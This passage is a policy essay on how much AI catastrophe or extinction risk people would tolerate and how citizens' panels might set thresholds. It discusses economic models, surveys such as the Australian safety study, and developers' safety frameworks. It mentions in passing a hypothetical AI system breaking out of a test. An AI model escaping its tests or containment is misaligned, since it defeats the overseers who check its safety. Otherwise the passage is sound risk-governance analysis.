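These percentages don't measure tolerance, because people may find a danger intolerable and still rank it below healthcare. They may not reflect settled priorities either. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the highest priority, but 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority. At least a third of the participants therefore gave both answers.

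### Deriving a figure from attitudes to personal risk

Some economists calculate how much extinction risk people should accept, given how they value money and their own lives, instead of asking them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year society uses it but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. A 1% chance of losing it therefore costs about as much as 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth using the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. The curvature of utility determines how soon that happens:

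| Curvature | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk levels for illustration. He also notes that the caution in the lower rows might not apply if AI made people live longer, because a benefit of extra life rather than extra money could justify a large risk of extinction.

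Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare permanent growth of 1.75% a year without advanced AI to much faster growth after a single, immediate risk of extinction. If AI raises growth to 30% and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is:

| Curvature | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
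| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 1 in 87,000 |

Their text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but their table and formula give 0.28%. They prefer a curvature above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support.

Curvature matters so much because above 1 there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner's figures also depend on how close people already are to that limit. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which living is no better than being dead. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's six years in their formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, so even economists who agreed on the curvature could differ more than fiftyfold on the acceptable risk.

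### One's own death and everyone's

In Jones's model, a gamble that is worthwhile for one person is also worthwhile for 8 billion, because each person gains from growth and each could die.

Critics of this step can point out that people who risk their own lives usually expect others to outlive them. If 8 billion people each take a separate 4% risk of death, about 320 million die and the rest survive. If they all share one gamble, there is a 96% chance that nobody dies and a 4% chance that everyone does. The risk to each person is the same, but only the shared gamble can end humanity. A miner may accept a dangerous job because the wages will support her children, but that reason no longer applies if the children would die in the same accident. Schelling's family had good reason to fly together, but other people would have outlived them if the plane had crashed.

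Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, make the related point that having children offsets the risk of individual death but not the risk of extinction. In later work, they suggest that any extra aversion to extinction would raise the discount rate, and they test several rates. But when extinction would be immediate, the discount rate can't represent a special objection to ending humanity. At a curvature of 1.5, raising the rate from 3% to 5% leaves the acceptable risk at 0.28%.

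The 2025 paper also concludes that people become more impatient when extinction is more likely, which gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. An analyst who treats low spending on prevention as a sign of tolerance might therefore mistake the effect of a higher extinction risk for greater tolerance of that risk.

### Kent's stricter limit

Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this a safe bound. Kent multiplied this bound by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. The figure of 120 was an upper limit, and Kent accepted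 that the true risk might be zero.

He then compared the collider with British policy on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 1 in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. Scaling that up to 6 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, each living 100 years, extinction would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives makes the limit ten million times stricter, at 1 in 10²² a year.

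Like the British line with a slope of −1, Kent's first limit keeps expected deaths constant, but it is about a thousand times stricter because he started from radioactive waste instead of chemical plants. The strictness of a limit therefore depends on its starting point as well as its slope.

Kent discusses the objection that his scaling ignores the benefits of the experiment, and admits it is partly fair, since a discovery might save many future lives. He also discusses the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so this rule could allow a risk ten million times higher than Kent's first limit. But the collider's risk would add to the asteroid's, and the same rule could be used to justify an equal risk for every later experiment.

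In practice, it may also be impossible to show that a technology meets such a limit. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* describes even a one in a million chance of error in a safety argument as alarmingly high. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 1 in 10¹⁵, but has a one in a million chance of being wrong, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100 million, ten million times the limit.

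### What a perfect reasoner would still have to decide

Respondents can fail to consider the future unless prompted, overlook that extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the loss of a large city, and give contradictory answers about priorities. These are psychological failures that a perfect reasoner would avoid, and better questions may reduce them.

Even people who reasoned perfectly would lack evidence about extreme events, and their reasoning would not settle how much the lives of people who might never exist should count. On Kent's figures, the answer to that moral question alone changes the limit by a factor of ten million. Millner adds that climate economists ordinarily judge outcomes, implicitly, by average welfare, which captures little of how bad it is for the population to shrink. He prefers to count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a critical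 level, which somebody has to choose.

Even if everybody answered these questions consistently, an official would still have to combine their answers. Millner shows that society's valuation of a catastrophe can be infinitely bad even when no individual's is. The result can depend on the most risk-averse people, however few they are. A researcher could avoid this by reporting the median answer, but those people would then have no more influence than anyone else, even though the loss would be irreversible.

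## What the public has said about tolerable AI risk

In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians how safe artificial intelligence should be and what they would give up to make it safer. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three results that bear directly on tolerance:

- 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
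- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years.

These questions go further than ordinary polls, which can show that people worry about a risk but not how much of it they would tolerate. For example, Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a Lowy Institute survey in which 65% said AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits.

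The survey's technical report dates from 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel's article summarises the questions but does not give their exact wording, the answer options or how the researchers recruited people. If the 933 were a random sample, chance error would be about three percentage points at most, so the wording is probably a bigger source of uncertainty. For example, people may have picked aviation from a list of industries, and the other options could have influenced their choice. Or they may have agreed with a statement about aviation, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

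### What "as safe as flying" could mean

Respondents apparently gave up nothing by asking for AI to be as safe as flying, a weakness the 1978 survey shared. Given that, it is a little surprising that 6% of Australians wanted AI to be less safe than flying. The phrase "AI systems" may also have made people think of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot rather than a disaster that kills millions.

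Noetel describes aviation's safety as a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and as about 150 deaths a year. The two measures agree for airlines because passengers take roughly 4.5 billion flights a year, but they could give very different limits for AI. The table assumes a population of 8 billion, 75 years until 2100, and a billion uses of AI a day. The usage figure is invented.

| What AI should match | Deaths allowed per year | Extinction risk by 2100 with the same expected deaths |
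|---|---|---|
| Total deaths from flying | 150 | 1 in 710,000 |
| The yearly risk to someone who takes four flights | 1,070 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The risk per flight, applied to each use of AI | 12,000 | 1 in 8,800 |

All the limits in the last column fit "as safe as commercial aviation", yet they differ by a factor of about 80. Even the strictest is about 15,000 times laxer than the British HSE's criterion line extended to extinction. That line allows a single site an expected 0.01 deaths a year from accidents of any given size, whereas the strictest limit allows 150 a year from a whole industry.

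Some respondents may not have had a number in mind. Most people know that aircraft need certificates, pilots need licences and investigators examine every crash, so respondents who wanted AI to meet aviation's standards may have wanted the same kind of supervision. Other answers make this plausible. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. Anyone who meant supervision expressed a clear view about policy, but it would be wrong to convert that view into a tolerance for 150 deaths a year.

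### Rebuilding the 4,000-fold gap

Noetel says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. He doesn't show the calculation, but one can work backwards from his figures. At 150 airline deaths a year, 4,000 times as many is 600,000. That fits his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill 600,000 people a year if each carried about 330.

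The figure of 600,000 deaths a year must be an average that spreads a possible catastrophe over many years, since nobody expects AI to kill that many people every year. Noetel cites forecasts that put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million expected deaths, so at a 2% chance, the catastrophe would have to kill 2.25 billion people. The higher ratio of 30,000 implies about 340 million expected deaths, so at a 12% chance, the catastrophe would have to kill 2.8 billion. Both ratios therefore make sense if an average catastrophe kills roughly a third of humanity.

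Such an average could come from combining extinction with smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Suppose that this 3% is part of the 12%, and that the remaining 9% represents disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths are then

0.03 × 8 billion + 0.09 × 800 million = 312 million,

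or about 4.2 million a year. That is 28,000 times the number of airline deaths, close to Noetel's 30,000. He may have calculated it another way, but it's hard to reach ratios this large without counting expected deaths from something close to extinction.

The aircraft comparison is misleading. Five crashes a day would kill people steadily, like hazard A, while the forecasts are of a small chance of an enormous disaster, more like hazard B. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, there is a 98% chance that none of these deaths happen by 2100. We can't infer how people feel about a 2% chance of losing a third of humanity from their refusal to board one of those planes. They might find it worse, since no one could recover from extinction, but the comparison with flying doesn't show this.

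### How bad a catastrophe?

The aviation answer and the 1% answer may also conflict. Half of the respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, so it seems up to half would accept it in return for the benefits on offer. If everyone answered both questions and nobody was undecided about the second, at least 44% asked for aviation's level of safety and also accepted the 1% risk. Whether they contradicted themselves depends on how many deaths they imagined.

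The next table is based on the strictest reading of the aviation answer, 150 deaths a year, and on the assumption that the 1% risk also covers the period to 2100.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Chance by 2100 that averages 150 deaths a year | A 1% risk, compared with that limit | A 2% forecast, compared with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 710,000 | 7,100 times higher | 14,000 times higher |
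| 800 million | 1 in 71,000 | 710 times higher | 1,400 times higher |
| 1 million | 1 in 89 | slightly lower | 1.8 times higher |

The two answers are thousands of times apart if respondents imagined extinction, but almost the same if they imagined a disaster that kills a million people. In the second case, a forecast of 2% is less than twice the risk they would tolerate. The size of Noetel's gap therefore depends at least as much on what "catastrophe" means as on the public's attitude to risk.

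Experts use "catastrophe" for disasters of very different sizes. IDM describes a study by two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 categories of AI risk. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought that 18 of the categories each had a more than 10% chance of causing one by 2030. A financial crash that killed nobody could count, so these forecasts are not necessarily worse than 2% by 2100, and they can't be compared with deaths in aviation. IDM adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. Those frameworks reflect the judgment of the people who wrote them, which the public may or may not share.

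### The 1% gamble

The aviation question and the 1% question also differ in what people get in return for the risk. Someone could insist on extreme safety for an ordinary product and still take a larger risk to solve climate change. That would fit the view that people accept or reject an option as a whole, rather than judging its level of risk alone.

The refusals are therefore more informative than the aviation answer, because the benefits on offer were so large. If the catastrophe would kill her at once, a woman who expects to live another 40 years would gain a 99% chance of living another 60 by taking the gamble, which averages 59.4 years. If she cared only about her life expectancy, she should accept a risk of up to one in three. Yet half of the respondents apparently refused a 1% risk, which is about 33 times smaller.

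Some may have been thinking of their children or humanity's future, which this calculation omits. Others may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or refused to gamble with other people's lives at any odds.

Noetel reports answers at only one level of risk, so they don't show the highest risk people would accept. Most of those who refused might accept 0.5%, or hardly any might accept even 1 in a million. Researchers could find out by asking separate groups about different levels of risk, describing the same benefits to each group and stating the number of deaths.

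Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimate far exceeds what the public will tolerate. That estimate is 2%, twice the 1% risk that half of the sample rejected despite exceptional benefits. This is good evidence that about half of the respondents would not tolerate AI if they believed the forecast, but weak evidence about the other half, who might accept 2% as well as 1%. The conclusion that the risk is *far* beyond what the public as a whole will tolerate depends on the aviation answer and on the assumption that people meant a number of deaths.

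A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 would give each person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 7,500, slightly above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for people near a large plant. A limit on individual risk might therefore almost allow it. Respondents who refused the 1% chance were stricter than such a limit, perhaps because they cared about everyone dying at once.

### Waiting ten years, or fifty

The question about delay did involve giving something up. People would have to wait ten years for advanced AI and whatever it might bring, and 80% were willing. Noetel says most people supported even a 50-year delay.

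If the catastrophe is extinction, cutting its probability from 5% to 0.5% prevents 360 million expected deaths. Suppose that advanced AI would also save 10 million lives a year through better medicine. A ten-year delay that achieved this reduction would then lead to 100 million deaths, fewer than it prevented, so it would be worthwhile. A 50-year delay with the same reduction would lead to 500 million deaths, more than it would prevent among people alive at any one time. People could still support the longer delay if they valued future generations or doubted that AI would save so many lives. But they may have supported it because nobody pointed out the deaths it would cause. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the reduction prevents only 45,000 expected deaths, and on these assumptions even a ten-year delay would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

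Support seems to have fallen as the delay grew, which suggests people took the length of the wait into account. It would be more useful to know whether they also took the probabilities into account. If 80% of people would wait ten years to cut a risk from 5% to 0.5%, far fewer should wait as long to cut it from 0.005% to 0.0005%, since that would prevent a thousandth as many deaths.

People who supported the delay preferred a 0.5% risk of catastrophe to a 5% risk, but they might not tolerate 0.5% either, and a better option might have attracted them more. The result is still useful because a government might have to choose between speed and caution. Respondents also preferred caution when Noetel and his colleagues asked about policy more generally. When they had to choose, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. However,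 respondents couldn't say that they worried about neither.

### The OECD consultation and the experts beside it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ran something closer to a regulator's consultation. Between July and October 2024, anyone could use its website to comment on thresholds for advanced AI, and 45 people did. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses alongside a separate survey of 166 experts.

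Many of the 45 were specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had each written one of the three papers that participants recommended most often. The consultation had six open questions, none of them about how much risk would be tolerable. They covered useful publications, limits based on the computing power used to train a model, other kinds of limit, ways of setting limits, what should happen to systems that exceed them, and any other advice.

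Thirteen participants nevertheless discussed limits based on the probability and severity of harm. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Twelve stressed expert assessment in setting limits, and eight stressed consulting the public. Like HSE's 2007 consultation on societal risk, the exercise shows what interested professionals think about the method but provides almost no evidence of what the public would tolerate.

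The expert survey does show how much influence specialists would give the public. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but were neutral about basing them on the risks people seem to accept in common activities such as driving (−0.02).

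No statement proposed surveying the public on what level of risk is acceptable, so the experts had no chance to support or reject the idea. Their responses therefore don't show that they did not want to ask the public. The statement about expert opinion proposed surveying experts on that question. The last statement described revealed preferences, Starr's method, which there are good reasons to doubt.

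They did say who should contribute when somebody sets a threshold:

| Source of input | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts rated the public's input lowest, though they still favoured including it. Some warned that lay people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That objection is fair if the public is asked how to evaluate a model, but weaker if it is asked how much danger people should have to live with. The experts also rated input from AI companies well above input from the public, although they agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. If the danger is extinction, "the people most affected" and "the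 public" are the same people, so the difference between the last two rows is hard to defend.

The experts' favourite arrangement was a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others (average 1.08). They disagreed with leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42) and rejected leaving it to companies alone (−1.43). They also supported a structure much like HSE's, in which a risk would be unacceptable above one limit (1.25) and broadly acceptable below another (0.91), and companies would have to keep reducing risks in between under ALARP (0.90). They were not asked to put a number on either limit, and on average they were neutral (0.00) on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for such limits to be used as strict rules.

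### Ranking concerns in 2023

For an earlier exercise in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology, recruited a sample of 1,000 people that matched the American population in age, sex, income and region. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them, according to the project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023).

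Participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure as companies and governments tried to make AI safe. They chose between two possible endings at a time or added their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 endings and participants wrote 44, including the five most popular. The top ending was a warning against relying too much on something people don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to remove regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. Overall, participants cared more about good oversight than about any particular danger.

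The exercise ranked concerns but did not establish how much risk participants would tolerate. A participant who put regulation first might have tolerated a 1% chance of catastrophe or none at all. The organisers also removed suggestions they could not act on, giving as an example one that said humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That made sense when the aim was to find risks for OpenAI to measure, but in a study of tolerance it would have left out people who thought no level of AI risk was acceptable.

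## Whether a deliberating panel could set a usable threshold for frontier AI

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, already decide how much danger to impose on everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) objected in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. A panel of randomly selected lay people could make it instead, if evaluators and regulators could use the panel's answer.

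### What makes a threshold usable

A usable threshold has to pass four tests:

- It is clear, which means it states the harm, the period and the people at risk.
- It is stable, which means separate panels give roughly the same answer, and rewording the question changes it little.
- It is checkable, which means someone can estimate whether a particular system exceeds it.
- It is enforceable, which means someone has to act when a system does.

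"A 1% risk of catastrophe" is unclear. A much better wording is "a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that this model contributes to an event that kills a million people anywhere in the world." Specifying "this model" matters because if 50 models each reach a limit of 1 in 100,000, the total risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The majority view held across the different wordings, but setting a threshold would also require people to agree on how much risk to accept.

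### Turning a tolerated risk into a capability threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm from an AI system. A capability threshold limits what a system can do before its developer has to add safeguards. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating its effect on the world. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled but too hard to check. It recommends that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

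Suppose a panel decides that one model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. Experts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from the AI's abilities to the harm. They estimate that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that an AI able to guide a beginner through the whole process would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

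added risk = 10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000 a year

That is 100 times the panel's limit. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to guide a beginner, and a developer whose model reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least 99% of these groups. If the experts had estimated 100 groups instead of ten, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9%. The developer's obligation thus depends on a guess about the number of attackers as well as on the panel's judgement.

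For this reason, Koessler and her colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Aviation regulators can apply thresholds more strictly. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can compare an aircraft with that limit because they have test data on its parts and long flight records.

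A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues add that whoever sets the limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these decisions. A panel could advise a regulator on all three, since none is purely technical.

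### What developers say they will tolerate

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies that 12 companies had published since then, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

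The exact percentages don't mean much, because the scores involve judgement and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of the same researchers. The missing numbers matter more, because when a company states no tolerance, outsiders can't easily work out the one implied by its choice of safeguards or notice when it loosens. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

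The law gives these policies some force. A company can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code leaves each company to define and justify the risks it considers acceptable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A rule like California's may encourage vagueness, because a company that alone decides what "unacceptable" risk means can hardly break a promise to avoid it. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading companies have thresholds for extra caution, but that there is no common benchmark.

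### The case for a panel

A panel can say which dangers are worth bearing for an AI model's benefits without knowing how the model works. It could also review later whether companies and officials had kept within any limit it set. It would be badly suited to investigating a technical failure, which takes specialist knowledge, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information. It could not manage an emergency either, but it could decide beforehand what officials may do in one.

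In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that a citizens' assembly could also help rivals trust each other. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, and each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone. But a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. Similarly, companies and governments might all prefer a shared slowdown, yet race because they expect the others to.

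Independent evaluators could report whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace. But if the companies hire the evaluators and write the thresholds, rivals have little reason to believe the reports. Landemore and Tang propose an international assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that every side could trust. This is a good argument against letting developers write their own thresholds, but it's less clear that the US and Chinese governments would trust a 500-member assembly more than their own intelligence services.

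Taiwan has some experience with such panels. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do about AI-generated scam advertisements. It then chose 447 people to match the population and seated them at tables of ten. According to Tang, an idea went forward only if the person who suggested it convinced the other nine. Tang says Taiwan now holds assemblies for each category of AI risk, where people harmed by AI help set the terms on which systems may enter the country.

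The scam assembly dealt with a harm that many people had already seen, and its members looked for remedies. The rule about convincing the whole table would work badly for setting a limit on risk. If one person in ten would accept no risk, either a table could never agree on a number, or that person would have to give way and the result would not show their refusal.

An older case from Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved a danger nobody had yet experienced. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another, and the mayor feared a plague. The city appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. The board held hearings for months and then allowed the research with safeguards (Observer, *When the Future Came to City Hall*, 2026).

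The board shows that lay people can reach a workable decision about a frightening new technology, but it set conditions and did not say what chance of a plague was tolerable. Its safeguards also closely resembled those scientists had already recommended, so the residents may have contributed consent more than new ideas about safety.

### Estimates too far apart to check a limit

One objection is that nobody can tell whether an AI system exceeds a precise limit, because estimates of the danger differ so much. The next table converts three estimates of the chance that AI ends humanity into yearly risks, on the artificial assumption that the risk is the same every year. The first row is the forecasting tournament's estimate. The Korea Times reports the estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes that of Evan Hubinger,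 a researcher at Anthropic.

| Source | Estimate | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the tournament | 3% this century | 1 in 2,500 |
| Hinton | 10–20% in 30 years | 1 in 280 to 1 in 130 |
| Hubinger | more than 10% in ten years | more than 1 in 95 |

The highest estimate is over 25 times the lowest, and people who consider the danger far-fetched would give figures much lower than these. The estimates also cover AI as a whole, so a regulator can't tell from them how much risk one new model would add.

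A limit can still be useful if every estimate falls on the same side of it. If a panel set a limit of 1 in a million a year for AI as a whole, all three estimates would exceed it at least 400-fold, and a regulator wouldn't need to know which was right. If the panel chose 1 in 1,000, the tournament experts would consider AI within the limit, while Hinton and Hubinger would not. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 10 million would think AI met either limit. People who disagreed about whether AI met the limit would at least be arguing about evidence, because the panel would already have settled how much danger the public should accept.

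### Evidence that changes faster than panels meet

Siu, who supports public deliberation and works at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, concedes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that AI policy often changes too fast for everyday views to be captured easily. If a panel meets for six months, the model it is assessing could be out of use before it reaches a verdict.

This matters less for a limit than for a verdict on a particular model. If an AI system unexpectedly breaks out of a test, people should raise their estimate of the risk, but they need not change the maximum risk they would accept. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public has lasted for decades while the plants it covers have changed. A panel would still have to meet again if the benefits or the alternatives changed, for instance if a much safer kind of AI were invented.

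Supporters have suggested several ways for a panel to keep up with AI progress. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one. A government testing centre could call the council back if advances in AI capabilities made its choices outdated.

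Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with a quick, rough draft. AI systems would question people around the world and summarise their answers within months. Online deliberation would then improve the draft, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it.

Landemore acknowledges a weakness in the quick first stage. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. A model that summarised the public's views could therefore distort them. This matters less for a numerical limit, because calculating a median does not require an AI to interpret anything, but it would affect the summary of people's reasons and conditions.

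### Organisers who influence the answer

A panel's organizers decide which of the estimates above its members hear. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training material, including some who work for the companies whose models the council was judging. Campaigners can also influence who gives evidence. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, an appeal to people worried about AI, encourages scientists who share that concern to appear on television so that assembly members will think of inviting them.

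An organiser can detect such influence by giving separate panels different witnesses. A limit is how much risk people would accept, so it shouldn't depend on how much risk a witness thinks there is. If panels set stricter limits after hearing from Hubinger than after hearing from someone who thinks the danger is remote, the members may be confusing how much risk they would accept with how much there is, or the witnesses may have changed the members' views of how bad the harm would be.

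### Who would have to act

A clear and stable limit achieves little if everyone can ignore it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded from a global citizens' assembly on climate change that institutions do not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. A temporary panel is poorly placed to apply that pressure because its members disperse afterwards. Landemore compares her proposed global document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which may gain influence over decades. A limit on AI may need to take effect sooner.

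In the United States, nobody currently has to act on such a limit. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body to coordinate safety tests, modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator. But Austin points out that nobody oversees the AI body, whereas a government agency oversees the financial one. President Trump has also threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that try to slow down.

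The new Congress might change this. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but doubts it could get the 67 needed to override a presidential veto. Frazier's proposal to use federal contracts would avoid a general ban, but the government would still have to agree to it.

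Some critics would not want a panel to have this power. *Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of Landemore's latest book, argues that her wider plan to replace elected politicians would be undemocratic. The objection is weaker against a panel that only recommends a limit, because elected politicians could adopt or reject its recommendation and voters could punish them for the decision.

### Five kinds of answer

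A panel does not have to produce a probability. The table compares five kinds of answer, assuming the panel words each one as well as it can.

| Answer | Clear | Stable | Checkable | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An absolute probability | Yes | Doubtful | Only roughly | Only if people trust the estimates |
| A comparison, such as "no riskier than the last model" | If the baseline is precise | Untested | Often | Yes |
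| An exchange rate between delay and risk | Yes | Untested | Rarely | By someone who can order a delay |
| A ranking of harms | Yes, but sets no limit | Fairly | Nothing to check | No |
| Conditions on evidence and process | Yes | Untested | Yes | Yes |

People can directly state how much risk they would tolerate only by giving an absolute probability. That answer is also the most sensitive to changes in format and examples, like those that drastically shifted people's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI.

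Comparative thresholds avoid tiny probabilities, and evaluators can run the same tests on two models. But risk can accumulate if the baseline is always the previous model. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Several companies already measure their risk against that of competitors, and Stelling and her colleagues warn that standards could slip across the industry. A fixed baseline such as "no riskier than flying" avoids this drift, but the Australian survey showed that it is hard to interpret.

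A panel could set an exchange rate between delay and risk, which fits the view that people accept options rather than risks. For example, it might accept up to two years of delay for each percentage point cut from the chance of a catastrophe. A six-month safety programme would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance by at least a quarter of a point. But if experts' estimates of the cut range from 0.01 to 2 points, the longest delay the rate could justify ranges from about a week to four years. The rate also sets no upper limit on the remaining risk.

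Rankings seem fairly stable, judging by the Carnegie Mellon groups, and regulators could use them to decide which dangers to work on first. They could also help set limits if the panel said how much stricter one limit should be than another. For example, it might want the limit for a biological attack to be 100 times stricter than the limit for a cyberattack on a power grid. Somebody would still have to set one of those limits before the other could be calculated.

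Conditions are the easiest to check. A panel might say that no company may release a model until evaluators chosen by someone else have tested it for 60 days and published their findings. A regulator can check whether that happened without estimating any probability. Conditions can also cover the questions that *Who controls AI* (Tang, 2026) treats as decisive, such as whether people can challenge an AI system's decisions and who takes responsibility when it fails.

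But a company could meet every condition and still release a dangerous model. Someone has to decide which findings are bad enough to stop a release, and that decision again depends on how much risk is tolerable. A rough probability would help even if nobody could enforce it directly. If a panel said it would tolerate a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, experts could use that figure to choose the capability thresholds, and the conditions would ensure that somebody tested models against them.

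### A trial of parallel panels

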